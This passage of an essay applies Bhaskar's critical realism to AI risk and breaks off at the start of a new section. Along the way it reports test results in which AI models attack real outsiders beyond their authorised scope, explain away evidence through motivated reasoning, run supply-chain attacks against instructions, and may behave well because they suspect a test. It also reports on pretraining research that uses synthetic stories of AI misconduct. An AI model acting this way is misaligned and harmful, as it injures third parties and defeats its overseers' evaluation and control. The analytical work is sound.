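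OpenAI later built a test based on the incident, in which a model faces a difficult or impossible task and may exceed its permissions. OpenAI reports that its model GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards it has in public use, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, while its GPT-6 Astra never did. Sol's result suggests that the behaviour in July was not a fluke. Astra's result is evidence of a lower propensity in that situation, but it doesn't show that Astra couldn't carry out such an attack. A model that recognised the test and behaved well for that reason would also have scored 0%.

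## Whether something people build can be independent of their knowledge

When Bhaskar introduced intransitive objects in 1975, he described them as things "not produced by men at all". No AI model fits that description. Companies buy the chips, engineers choose the training data, and both rely on theories about how networks learn. A constructivist could therefore accept Bhaskar's distinction and use it against the realist. If people make AI systems out of their own ideas, the powers of those systems might be products of discourse, just as metaphors and theories are.

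In 1710 the Neapolitan philosopher Giambattista Vico argued that people can fully know only what they have made, which includes geometry but not nature, since God made nature. Developers seem to know their models less well than chemists know mercury, which is the opposite of what Vico's principle would imply if it applied to machines. OpenAI, for example, discovered that agents it had meant to isolate had found a way to communicate. But such surprises don't fix Bhaskar's definition, which still excludes anything that people produce.

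### How Bhaskar changed the definition

The 1975 wording requires that nobody produced the object and that it would carry on in the same way if there were no people. Richards (2017), in *On the Intransitive Objects of the Social (or Human) Sciences*, traces how Bhaskar relaxed both conditions. By the last chapter of the 1975 book, Bhaskar cared more about distinguishing causal laws from patterns of events than about distinguishing a world with people from one without them. That chapter also contains what Richards takes to be Bhaskar's first social example of an intransitive object, the mass unemployment of the 1930s. People had made the economy in which it happened, but it happened even though the orthodox economics of the time barely allowed for it. It prompted John Maynard Keynes to explain how a market could settle into a state where many people had no work.

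Bhaskar made the change explicit in *The Possibility of Naturalism* (1979), which asks how far people can study society in the same way as nature. A definition of "intransitive" that excluded everything people produce would have settled that question in advance. According to Richards, Bhaskar now applied the term to any cause that tends to produce events, provided it does so whether or not anyone has identified it. Under this definition, an object can depend on human beings and still be intransitive, as long as it is independent of the process by which investigators discover it.

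The chapter that Ehrbar reproduces supports this reading. In it Bhaskar says that social science may affect the things it studies, and that these may "in some cases not exist independently of it". His example is the sociology of social science, which would have nothing to study if there were no social science. On the 1975 definition, calling such a thing intransitive would be a contradiction. Bhaskar avoids the contradiction by separating two ideas:

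- *Causal interdependence* is the case in which beliefs about a thing help to cause its later states. Bhaskar regards it as common in society but not universal.
- *Existential intransitivity* is the independence of a thing, once it exists, from the investigation of it. It doesn't matter how the thing came to exist. Bhaskar thinks that every investigation presupposes this, in social science as much as in physics.

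He adds that an investigation, once begun, may "radically modify" its object. For example, a sociologist's interviews can change a family, but the family already had particular characteristics before the interviews began.

Other philosophers noticed that the meaning of "intransitive" had changed. One was Ted Benton, who criticised Bhaskar's account of the social sciences in *Realism and Social Science* (1981). Bhaskar replied to him in a postscript to the second edition of *The Possibility of Naturalism*, where he also addressed the complaint that he switches from one definition of the word to another. According to Richards, he answered that the term belongs to a family of concepts, including "structure" and "mechanism", that are defined in terms of one another.

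This explains why Bhaskar saw the change as a development of his idea, but the critics were right that he had changed the definition, since a prison is intransitive on the later definition but not on the earlier one. The change would damage his argument if he had proved something about things like mercury and then assumed it about things like prisons. The argument from experiment seems to avoid this problem. Its second premise was that a teacher who pumps air out of a tube does not create the law of gravity. That establishes independence from the experiment, which is roughly the sense Bhaskar adopted in 1979, and it never depended on what would happen in a world without people.

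Applying the argument to an AI model requires care about when training and testing happen. The company that trains a model, and so gives it its powers, often tests it too, sometimes before training is finished. This makes it easy to confuse "OpenAI produced this ability" with "OpenAI's test produced this ability". Only the first follows from the fact that people build AI systems.

### Mercury, a bridge, money and a model

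Bhaskar's two definitions together contain three kinds of independence. A thing is independent of human existence if it would continue much as it is after everyone vanished. It is independent of human production if nobody made it. It is independent of investigators' beliefs if its properties at a given moment don't depend on what the people studying it believe at that moment. Bhaskar doesn't separate the three this way, but doing so makes his examples easier to sort.

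| | Human existence | Human production | Investigators' present beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | independent | independent | independent |
| A bridge | independent for a while | dependent | independent |
| Money | dependent | dependent | independent of most investigators |
| A model with fixed weights | partly independent | dependent | independent |

Mercury has all three kinds, which may be why Bhaskar didn't need to separate them at first.

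People have to build a bridge, but once built it can exist without them until it decays. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State opened in July 1940. Its engineers had used an advanced theory of suspension bridges to design an unusually slender deck. That November, in a wind of about 40 miles an hour, the deck twisted until it broke. The theory had helped determine the bridge's shape, but it did not cover this behaviour. Vico's principle that we know what we make fails here because people can make something knowing only enough to get it to stand up, and the finished bridge also has properties its makers did not have in mind.

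Money is a harder case. The philosopher Peter Winch argued that social things do not exist *as* social things apart from the concepts people have of them. Without the concept of money, a banknote is a piece of printed paper. Bhaskar replies that Winch assumes only material objects can count as real, whereas science also counts something as real if it has effects. A magnetic field is invisible but moves iron, and concepts have effects too. Social life also always involves more than concepts. In Bhaskar's example, which Richards quotes, being in prison involves physical separation from everyone else as well as an idea of what one is doing.

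Money depends on what people believe, but hardly ever on what a particular investigator believes. An economist who decides that the dollar is worthless can still spend it, though if everybody came to agree, the dollar would be worthless. A few investigators are influential enough to affect what they study. Suppose a respected analyst reports that a sound bank is unsound and about to fail. Depositors withdraw their savings, and the bank fails. The sociologist Robert Merton used a bank run as his main example when he introduced the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948. The analyst's belief helped cause the failure, which is causal interdependence. But the bank was sound when the analyst wrote that it wasn't, so the report was wrong at the time. Another analyst with access to the accounts could have shown this on the same day.

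A trained AI model consists largely of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In many AI products, the weights stay fixed after training until the developer issues a new version. If people disappeared, the file containing the weights would remain intact on its disks, though there would soon be no electricity to run the model. The model would then have a power that nobody was left to use, like gunpowder in a sealed keg.

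An AI model differs from a society in a respect that Bhaskar considered important. He held that a society does not exist independently of its effects. A custom that nobody follows or remembers is no longer a custom, but a model that nobody runs still exists. He also held that nobody can close a social system experimentally, so social scientists never get a decisive test. Researchers can, however, copy a model exactly, give each copy the same input, alter one component and compare the results. People make AI models much as they make institutions, but they can study them in some of the ways they study chemicals. This is true only of the model itself, because the company that sells it and the people who use it form an open social system.

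The argument for AI risk requires that what a model can do be independent of what investigators believe about it. If a model can break into a company's network, it can do so whether or not the security staff think it can, and the danger comes partly from the chance that they are wrong. The argument starts from the fact that developers produce these systems without fully controlling the result, so it doesn't require that the systems be independent of human production.

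The word "misaligned" complicates this slightly, because whether a system is misaligned depends on what its makers intended. If they decided that they wanted exactly what it was doing, it would stop being misaligned without any change in its weights. But misalignment still doesn't depend on investigators' beliefs, because investigators can be mistaken about whether a system has the aims its makers wanted. A program's ability to break into a network doesn't depend even on its makers' intentions. A break-in is unauthorised only because somebody owns the network and decides who may use it, but the program's ability to get the data out is the same whether or not it has permission.

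Intransitivity is also easy to confuse with autonomy. A system that resists its operators would behave independently of human control. A pocket calculator does not, but it is still an intransitive object in Bhaskar's later sense.

### An experiment in which talk about AI changes AI

Bhaskar used a magnet to illustrate the difference between a thing and the thought of it. A magnet moves iron filings, but the thought of the magnet, which is a product of science, culture and history, has no appreciable effect on iron. The thought of an AI system, however, can affect AI systems once somebody writes it down. Developers train language models on vast amounts of text, including warnings that AI systems will deceive people and seize power, so what people write about today's systems becomes part of the training data for the next ones.

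*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this matters by comparing four language models that differed mainly in what their training text contained about AI. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and was trained on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words).

The baseline model trained on unfiltered text, mostly from the web. For the "filtered" model, the researchers removed most discussion of AI, along with material about evil non-human minds such as HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The filter flagged about 9% of the main body of text. The remaining two models trained on the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, which made up roughly 1% of the total. In one set, AI systems in high-stakes situations do something misaligned. In the other, they behave well in similar situations, and the documents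 explain why they didn't take the misaligned action. Other AI models wrote the nearly 15 million documents as news articles, research papers, lecture transcripts, science fiction and film plots.

To measure the effect, the researchers used 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering two possible actions. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from blog posts, podcast transcripts and textbook chapters about AI safety. One is based on *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which an AI system has to design its own successor. The model under test can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals, or secretly make it loyal to the model's own values. The researchers made sure the misaligned options would be useful for many goals, following Bostrom's account of instrumental convergence. They generated training documents to match 2,671 questions and none to match the other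 1,503, so they could see whether an effect carried over to situations the documents hadn't covered.

| Training text | Misaligned answers, questions with matching documents | Misaligned answers, questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Most talk of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved examples added | 9% | 6% |

Adding examples of good behaviour cut the rate of misaligned answers from 45% to 9% (bottom row), and the improvement carried over almost completely to the other questions. The researchers made only one training run for most of these conditions because each took about 20,000 hours of processor time, so they couldn't measure how much the results would vary by chance. A difference of 36 percentage points is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the six-point difference produced by the misaligned examples might be.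 That smaller difference also disappeared on the questions without matching documents.

A model that guessed at random would pick the misaligned action half the time, so neither 45% nor 51% shows that a model favoured misaligned actions overall. These models had at most a weak preference for the aligned action until the extra documents gave them a stronger one. The average matched question had more than 2,700 documents of each kind, which comes close to teaching the model the test. The unmatched questions are therefore the fairer measure, and on those the evidence that existing talk about AI has a harmful effect is the comparison between 40% and 22%. The filter removed neutral discussion of AI as well as frightening stories, so the comparison can't show which of the two made the difference.

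Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same further training, the kind companies use to make models helpful and safe. When also instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the baseline gave misaligned answers 34% of the time and the model trained on well-behaved examples 9%. Even the model trained on misaligned examples did better than the baseline. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target. When they added the misaligned examples only near the end of the initial training, some of the harmful effect lasted.

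The experiment measures which of two written options a small model selects, not what a capable system would do with access to a real network. The researchers acknowledge this and describe their results as measuring propensities. Within those limits, the experiment is good evidence that text about AI can change how AI models behave.

### Whether existential intransitivity survives

The researchers call the effect "self-fulfilling" misalignment and alignment. The comparison with Merton's bank is only partly right, because depositors have to believe the analyst before they withdraw their money, whereas nobody had to believe the synthetic documents. AI models wrote them to order, and some were openly fiction. A model trains on the text whatever its author thought, so a warning written to prevent misbehaviour could in principle contribute to it. The writing, rather than the belief, is the cause,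 though people often write because of what they believe.

Causal interdependence is clearly present. Let $D_1$ be the writing about AI that exists when developers train a model $M_1$. People study that model and publish what they find, which becomes part of the writing $D_2$ that developers use for a later model $M_2$:

$$D_1 \rightarrow M_1 \rightarrow D_2 \rightarrow M_2$$

$D_2$ doesn't affect $M_1$. If a journalist writes tomorrow that a certain model is deceptive, the article may affect that model's successors, but it doesn't alter weights that the developer fixed last spring. Someone who wants to know whether the journalist is right has to examine $M_1$, and the article isn't evidence of its own truth. The bank example had the same structure, except that a bank's soundness on a given afternoon depends partly on what its depositors believe that afternoon, whereas the model's weights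 don't depend on anybody's current beliefs.

The experiment gives a reason to think the researchers were studying something independent of them. They supplied the documents, the questions and the definition of a misaligned answer, so nearly everything in the study was a transitive object, but they didn't choose the results. The model trained on misaligned examples did better than the baseline after the later training, and at one stage of the initial training it seemed to become more aligned while the researchers were still giving it misaligned examples. They say they lack clear explanations for several such effects. There would have been nothing to explain if the models' tendencies were just what the researchers thought about them.

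A constructivist can object that this establishes little, because on Bhaskar's later definition almost anything is intransitive, including beliefs. A historian who studies what Yudkowsky thought in 2001 can be wrong about it, so Yudkowsky's thoughts are intransitive objects for the historian. Bhaskar accepts this, and Richards notes that he argues that both beliefs and meanings are intransitive. The objection is correct that existential intransitivity establishes very little about AI. It means only that if a model has a certain tendency, the tendency doesn't depend on anyone having found it. It doesn't follow that any model has a dangerous tendency. But the claim is enough to show that the argument that AI systems must match the stories about them, because people make the systems partly out of those stories, fails.

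An AI system that searches the web may read an article about itself and respond differently in its next conversation, though its weights are the same. Its input has changed but its disposition hasn't, and testers can treat the article as one more condition to vary. AI systems don't always have fixed weights, though, and one whose weights changed continually as people used it would be harder to study, because an investigator's questions would become part of its training. Bhaskar's definition covers this case, since he allows that an investigation may radically modify its object. Each result would be true or false of the system at one moment, but it would go out of date quickly, perhaps before the tester had finished.

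Bhaskar thought that the two main traditions in social science each get one half of this wrong. Positivism, which models social science on the search for regular patterns in nature, tends to ignore interdependence. Hermeneutics, which treats social science as the interpretation of meanings, tends to "dissolve intransitivity". People who write about AI can make either mistake. A tester could report a model's rate of misaligned answers as if it were a natural constant like the density of mercury, even though a different collection of text would have produced a different rate. A critic could conclude from the text's influence that there are no facts about the model beyond what people say about it.

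The experiment also changes what a history of AI risk ideas can show. For most subjects, we learn nothing about an object by tracing the origins of beliefs about it. But a historian who documents how people have written about AI is documenting part of what developers train models on, and therefore a possible cause of how the models behave. The villain stories that Vetter and colleagues found may be an example. The genealogists of AI risk haven't made this argument, and it wouldn't help those who want to show that the danger is unreal. If stories about murderous machines make real machines slightly worse, the stories are a reason for more concern. Genealogists who made this argument would still need to test the models, because the effect of a given body of text is hard to predict, as the unexpected improvement after further training showed.

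### A wider transitive dimension

Some critical realists draw a different conclusion from the fact that people change what they study. Mervyn Hartwig, who edited the *Dictionary of Critical Realism*, argues that the transitive dimension has to include "everything currently being affected by human praxis" (what people do). On this view, a model that engineers are still adjusting would belong to the transitive dimension, along with the theories they use to adjust it.

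The proposal has the advantage of accounting for how engineers' present ideas influence the way a model in training turns out. But it also makes many other things transitive, including the climate, most large rivers and the number of cod in the North Atlantic, because people are currently affecting all of them. The term then no longer distinguishes scientists' ideas about cod from the cod themselves.

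Holland (2019), in *Enlightened Common Sense II*, keeps Hartwig's observation while avoiding this problem. He distinguishes the transitive dimension of *science*, which covers the ideas and social arrangements that go into an inquiry, from the transitive dimension of *reality*, which covers whatever human activity is affecting. A half-trained model belongs to the transitive dimension of reality because engineers are changing it. It is also intransitive in relation to science because an engineer who measures it can get the answer wrong. The distinction works, but it gives "transitive" two meanings, which may not be ideal for a word whose changing meaning had already caused trouble. Saying that people are still changing the model and may be mistaken about it makes the same point without these terms.

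Holland also warns against treating "intransitive" as another word for "real". Theories, texts and metaphors are as real as anything else. Separating talk about AI risk from AI systems can wrongly suggest that the talk is an illusion. The talk is as real as the systems by Bhaskar's causal test because it has effects, and Tice and colleagues detected them in their experiment.

### The same model as tool and as object

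Whether something is transitive or intransitive depends on its role in an inquiry. Hartwig says that anything in the transitive dimension can also be seen as passing into the intransitive one, and AI models often do this. In the pretraining experiment, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions and models including GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite wrote training documents, so all of them were tools for producing knowledge. In a study of Claude Opus 4.5's behaviour, the same model would be the intransitive object. So nobody can classify AI systems permanently as instruments or as independent things with powers.

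The double role creates a practical difficulty that stains don't. If the model that writes the questions is wrong about what good behaviour is, the test will contain the error. The error may also enter the training documents and, through them, the model being tested. That model would then score well because it shares the error. People would have to check the questions against something other than the opinion of another model with similar training.

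A model's powers also depend on its surroundings, including its social surroundings. The sociologist Douglas Porpora, whose work Richards uses, argues that social relations such as that between employer and employee exist and have consequences "whether or not any actors are aware of them". The same is probably true of the relations around an AI system. Suppose a company gives a model an administrator's account, and nobody remembers that the account can also approve payments. The model can then move money. This power comes partly from its weights and partly from its position in the company, and the staff know about neither. An investigator would have to study both the weights and the company to find the danger.

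The sociologist Margaret Archer, a leading critical realist, argued in essays such as *Considering AI Personhood* (2019) that an AI could in principle be a person. In her view, a person needs certain powers, including a first-person perspective and the ability to reflect on what one cares about, but doesn't need a human body. Part of her argument is a proposal about how to use the word "person", which people could accept or reject without learning anything about machines. The rest is a claim that a machine could have these powers, which might be false even if everyone agreed on the definition.

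Rejecting Archer's view does not rule out AI risk, even if only a person could turn against anyone. The powers that worry security staff are much more modest than those Archer requires. A program can copy a password file without having a first-person perspective, and this harms the owner of the file even if nobody intended any harm.

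## From present powers to a future catastrophe

In Bhaskar's later sense, a thing is intransitive only once it exists. If a model can copy a password file, that power exists today, and a tester who denies it is wrong. But a future catastrophe doesn't exist yet, so it has no date, size or number of victims for anyone to be wrong about.

Bhaskar's 1975 list of intransitive objects includes possibilities, but a possibility in his sense belongs to things that already exist. The claim "This system could shut down that power grid" may be true now because of how engineers built the system and the grid, even if no blackout ever follows.

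Some philosophers think that future events are as real as past ones and lie elsewhere in time. Morgan (2024), in *Theory as time travel*, contrasts static and dynamic theories of time and says much of the debate is about whether the present has a special status. If the static view is right, the statement "AI will cause a catastrophe in 2040" is already true or false. But nobody can examine 2040 yet, so the evidence still has to come from things that exist now.

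### What exists before anything goes wrong

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, with the right tools and access, has the power to find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) later tested Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on a simulated company network called Zero Energy, which has strong security and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that Astra broke through in all 11 runs that finished and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. A setup error helped the two newer models by giving them more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended, though it did not give them login credentials.

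Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He also noted that many real networks may be less secure than the simulated one. A break-in depends on the target and its defenders as well as on the model, and a catastrophe would depend on further conditions.

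| | What exists now | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Powers | Models that can get through a well-defended simulated network | Whether anyone runs them against a real one, or they attack one unasked |
| Vulnerabilities | Old systems that their owners can't patch | Whether the owners take them offline first |
| Institutions | Security teams, company safeguards, government testers | Whether they notice an attack in time |
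| Incentives | A median cost of $168 for each successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra | Whether attackers find it worth paying, and whether companies hold models back |

An investigator can be mistaken today about anything in the middle column. The things listed there could interact to produce a catastrophe, or they could produce an ordinary year in which security teams repair some damaged servers.

Beliefs can also change the outcome. Haigh advised organisations to disconnect systems that don't need the internet and to fix weaknesses within hours. If they follow his advice and attacks fail as a result, the warning may look exaggerated even though it was right about what the models could do, and someone who predicted a quiet year may have been right only by luck. This is causal interdependence again, but here a prediction helps to prevent what it predicts.

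### Why explaining is easier than predicting

The philosopher Carl Hempel held that explanation and prediction have the same logical form. In his view, explaining an event means showing that someone who knew the relevant laws and starting conditions could have predicted it. Bhaskar rejected this because he thought laws describe tendencies, whose effects other causes can block.

Strict prediction needs a closed system, which is rare outside a laboratory. Prediction is harder still in society, because people learn and so change the mechanisms themselves. Bhaskar concluded that social scientists should judge their theories by how well they explain events.

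After an event, investigators know what happened and can work backwards. In *A Realist Theory of Science*, Bhaskar describes four steps for doing this. Investigators break the event into its components, redescribe the components in theoretical terms, work back to the causes that could have produced them, and use evidence to eliminate some of those causes.

An investigation that AISI began in July 2026 roughly follows this pattern, though AISI doesn't mention Bhaskar. AISI had run one security challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 of those runs, agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions AISI counted. It had described some of its human targets as simulated, which may have been an honest mistake.

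In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in a simulation. They edited Mythos 5's summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. With about four additions, the model usually said, when asked, that an attack would do harm and was outside its task. Even with 16, it kept attacking in every sample. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it stopped in 22 of 25 samples.

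These results are strong evidence against an honest mistake. The researchers also considered whether Mythos 5 reasoned too poorly to interpret the evidence, but it gave more invalid arguments than less capable models from the same company. All the invalid arguments they found supported the conclusion that the target was simulated, which would have allowed the model to continue. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training favoured finishing tasks, though they describe their evidence about the training as relatively indirect.

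This is a fairly good explanation of what happened in July, but it doesn't predict what Mythos 5 would do if a company asked it to manage invoices. Järviniemi and colleagues say they have no evidence about how far their findings extend beyond cybersecurity challenges.

Bhaskar's argument against prediction rules out predictions that a given cause will always have a given effect, but it leaves room for probabilities. Forecasters predict tomorrow's rain quite well, even though the atmosphere is an open system. Insurers can't say who will crash a car next year but can estimate how many people will. Both succeed because they have many past cases and because the mix of causes stays fairly stable. Neither condition holds for AI catastrophe, which has no past cases and involves machines that change every few months.

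### Two models that scored zero

The concept of a tendency is more useful for conditional claims about the future. Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models on 100 simulated security challenges and recorded how often each attempted the final stage of an attack on outsiders. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 never did, so the two models look equally safe when judged only by outcomes.

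The written reasoning of GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 suggests otherwise. When GPT-5.5 held back, it mainly cited practical obstacles. Opus 5.5 mainly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside its task. GPT-5.5 also sometimes developed and tested an attack without trying to deliver it, while Opus 5.5 never got that far. So GPT-5.5 seems to have had a tendency that other causes blocked, and it might go further without those obstacles. Removing them would probably matter less for Opus 5.5.

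This interpretation relies partly on what the models wrote, which may not be what caused their behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues also found that newer Anthropic models were much more likely to suspect that their conduct was being tested, so Opus 5.5 may have behaved well because it suspected a test. Still, the two zeros alone would lead to the same prediction for both models, and the other evidence gives some reason to expect the models to differ.

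Other causes limited the damage in July. Schneier on Security's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026) says that Mythos 5 never solved the challenge in the runs where it misbehaved, and attributes this to human vigilance, internet platforms' defences and the model exhausting its token budget. Another target might have less vigilant staff or weaker defences, and anyone running the model could give it a larger budget.

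### Critical realists on the future

Morgan says critical realists tend to be sceptical about prediction and are sometimes hostile to it. Heikki Patomäki, a Finnish political economist and critical realist, thinks they should study the future anyway. He proposed a realist ontology for futures studies in 2006, and in his book *World Statehood* (2023), which Morgan reviews, he asks whether global political institutions could develop and last.

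Patomäki uses "causal complexes", rather than single mechanisms, and processes that unfold over time to build scenarios that connect the past and present with several possible futures. Each scenario is a conditional claim that a certain outcome could follow if these causes combine and people respond in a certain way. People who read it may then act to bring about or prevent that outcome. Patomäki allows that progress can reverse, and he doesn't assume that a world political community would last once built.

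Morgan questions Patomäki's optimistic assumption that humanity can get past its present dangers if people choose well. Perhaps every technological species destroys itself, which would be one explanation of why nobody has detected another civilisation. Humanity's survival so far doesn't refute this, because earlier generations lacked the capacity for planetary destruction and no other technological species is known for comparison. Nobody can rule out the possibility Morgan describes, but it isn't a possibility in Bhaskar's sense, because no one has identified a structure that would make every such species fail.

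Morgan nonetheless thinks that, under uncertainty, the rational course is the one that seems to offer hope. This is a reasonable reply to fatalism, since people who assume they will fail may not try. But it provides no evidence that they will succeed, and it gives little guidance about AI, where different courses can each seem to offer hope. I. J. Good hoped an ultraintelligent machine would save humanity, while the people who called for a pause in 2023 hoped to save it by waiting. Choosing between these courses requires some view of what the machines would do.

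In *Economics and Reality* (1997), the economist Tony Lawson, another critical realist, uses the term demi-regularities for patterns in open systems that are neither universal nor accidental. One of his examples is that productivity in Britain has often grown more slowly than in comparable countries. The pattern has exceptions, but it has occurred often enough to suggest a mechanism, and the contrast between countries helps economists look for it. Lawson uses such patterns mainly to find explanations, but they can also support cautious expectations while the relevant conditions last.

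The tests of AI models show at least one plausible demi-regularity. Mythos 5 took most of the unsanctioned actions in July, and in the later simulations it attempted the final stage of an attack most often, in 60% of runs. Astra came second with 32%, and no other model exceeded 8%. Because AISI modelled the simulated challenges on the July incident, the agreement between the two is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated tests would be.

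No such pattern holds between Astra and Sol. Astra misbehaved more often than Sol in AISI's simulations, but Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes a much broader simulation by OpenAI in which Astra misbehaved less often. Across 54,218 tasks, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73. Which of the two is more likely to misbehave therefore depends on what they are doing.

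### A million tasks

AISI first published its results for Astra in September 2026. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, report that the model took the most serious kind of unrequested harmful action in 29% of simulated runs. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives 29.2% for Astra, 6.3% for Sol and none for GPT-5.5. AISI had switched off the safeguards OpenAI uses to block such behaviour.

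Suppose that companies give Astra a million tasks. Suppose also that 1% of the tasks put it in a setting like the one AISI simulated, and that 10% of the harmful actions go ahead because nothing stops them. Both percentages are invented. The expected number of completed harmful actions is

$$1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.292 \times 0.10 = 292$$

If half of the actions go ahead instead of a tenth, the expected number is 1,460. Both calculations use the same test result, so the fivefold difference comes entirely from the assumption about the defences.

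Multiplying the figures assumes they are independent. Astra must be as likely to act in the real settings as in the simulated ones, and the defences must work as well where the model acts as they do elsewhere. The second assumption could easily fail, because a company that leaves a model unsupervised with internet access may both give it more opportunity to act and be less likely to notice when it does.

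Whether the tasks are independent affects the range of likely results but not the expected number. If each action has a separate 10% chance of getting through, the total will usually be within about 35 of 292. Suppose instead that every company relies on the same monitoring system, and there is a 10% chance that it has a flaw that lets everything through. Then there is a 90% chance that no actions are completed and a 10% chance that about 2,920 are. The expected number is still 292, but the danger is quite different, because people who could deal with a few hundred scattered incidents might not cope with ten times as many at once.

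The 29.2% may also be wrong for real work, because Souly and colleagues wrote their scenarios to bring out this kind of behaviour. Astra faced a hard challenge, earlier attempts had failed, and the internet seemed to be available by accident. In the ten scenarios that had most often triggered the behaviour, Astra took the most serious action in 26 of 50 runs. When the researchers added one sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, it did so in 4 of 49. At these rates, the example would have 520 completed actions without the sentence and about 82 with it.

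Astra may also have behaved differently because it suspected a simulation. In the later tests, Järviniemi and colleagues found that it described its tool results as fabricated in 89% of runs. A model that thinks its targets are fake might attack more freely than it would in a real network. Souly and colleagues think this may explain some of the behaviour, but they also saw Astra attack targets it had earlier described as probably real. The test could also have underestimated the rate, since some runs ended before the model had finished trying.

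Astra's rate of serious flags in OpenAI's broader simulation was about 0.06%, less than one four-hundredth of AISI's figure. The two percentages cover different tasks and count different kinds of behaviour, so they don't contradict each other, and neither is a general rate of misbehaviour for Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that even an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

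### From "could" to "how likely"

Even with a correct estimate of 292 harmful actions, calculating the probability of catastrophe requires knowing the chance that a single completed action leads to one. No test has measured that chance, though most such actions would presumably do limited damage. If the cases are independent, a chance of one in a million per action gives a probability of about 0.03% across all 292, while a chance of one in a thousand gives about 25%.

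Bhaskar's distinction can therefore support the claim that a catastrophe could happen by a particular mechanism. A good case for that claim would identify a power and the structure behind it, a vulnerability that the power can act on, and defences that can fail. Evidence could strengthen or weaken each part. But the distinction can't establish how probable the catastrophe is, because that depends on how often the power, the vulnerability and failed defences will combine in an open system.

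A real possibility can also be too unlikely to worry about. It is physically possible for all the air in a room to move into one corner, but physicists can calculate that this is extremely unlikely because they know how the molecules behave and can count their arrangements. Nobody can make a comparable calculation about what companies, governments and future AI models will do.

People still have to decide how much to spend on safety, and a rough probability of catastrophe may help them. Somebody who says 5% tells others how worried they are and can revise the number when new evidence arrives. But the 5% is a judgement made from incomplete evidence, and treating it as a measurement of the machine would be the epistemic fallacy.

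Mathur's article contains a forecast that shows how present powers enter a prediction. It says that models like Astra will rapidly increase attackers' ability to automate attacks on computer networks. The argument has roughly five premises:

1. Attackers already break into networks.
2. Some models can get through a well-defended simulated network without human help.
3. Attackers will get to use such models despite the developers' safeguards and monitoring.
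4. They will find a way into the target network, where AISI's test had placed the models by mistake.
5. They will avoid or outpace the people defending it.

The first premise is about what people already do, and the second is about a present power. The other three depend on what attackers, developers and defenders do next. AISI lists them as barriers between success in a test and effective use in the world, but Mathur thinks those barriers may not meaningfully stop an attack. The Zero Energy results strongly support the second premise but provide little evidence for the last three.

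The forecast is also fairly modest, since it predicts a growing ability rather than a particular attack. Attackers could become much better at automating break-ins without causing a catastrophe. The prediction that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100, which Bareis and colleagues found in the academic literature, needs many more premises, most of them about systems that nobody has built.

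## Whether the distinction settles the dispute between realists and constructivists

Someone who thinks AI risk is real and someone who thinks it is constructed can agree about what a model did in a test and who paid for the test, and still argue. Critical realists think such disputes rest on a misunderstanding, because each side is partly right. They have made that argument about science in general, so anyone who wants a version about AI has to work it out from theirs.

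### The argument for dissolving the dispute

Dean, Joseph and Norrie explain in *New Essays in Critical Realism* that Bhaskar deals with such standoffs by keeping what is true in each of two one-sided positions. Conventionalists, who stress the role of human agreement in theories, are right that descriptions of nature differ between periods and cultures, and positivists are right that nature limits which descriptions people can adopt. Bhaskar took a similar approach to the dispute in social science between people who want to explain human action by its causes and people who want to understand what it means to those who act.

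Applied to AI risk, the argument would run like this:

1. AI systems have causal powers that don't depend on what anyone knows about them (ontological realism).
2. People produce all knowledge of those powers in a particular time and society, and any of it can be wrong (epistemic relativism).
3. There can still be good reasons to prefer one account of the powers to another (judgemental rationality).
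4. The realist is right about the first premise, the constructivist is right about the second, and the two premises are compatible.
5. So the realist and the constructivist have nothing left to argue about.

The first premise works only with Bhaskar's later sense of "intransitive", which covers things people make. Dean and colleagues describe transitive things as "saturated with human activity or knowledge", and an AI model is saturated with both. If that were the definition, the model would be transitive, like the theories about it, and the first premise would fail.

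The second premise can be read in two ways. Critical realists mean that knowledge has a history and can be mistaken, but a reader might take "relativism" to mean that a claim is true only for the community that accepts it. The third premise is hard to keep on the latter reading, because nobody could be wrong by another community's standard. Dean and colleagues reject this reading when they say that their relativism leaves room for truth.

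On the weaker reading, the first two premises are compatible, as the mercury example showed. But the conclusion also requires that the two sides are arguing only because each thinks the other's premise rules out its own.

### Who would still disagree

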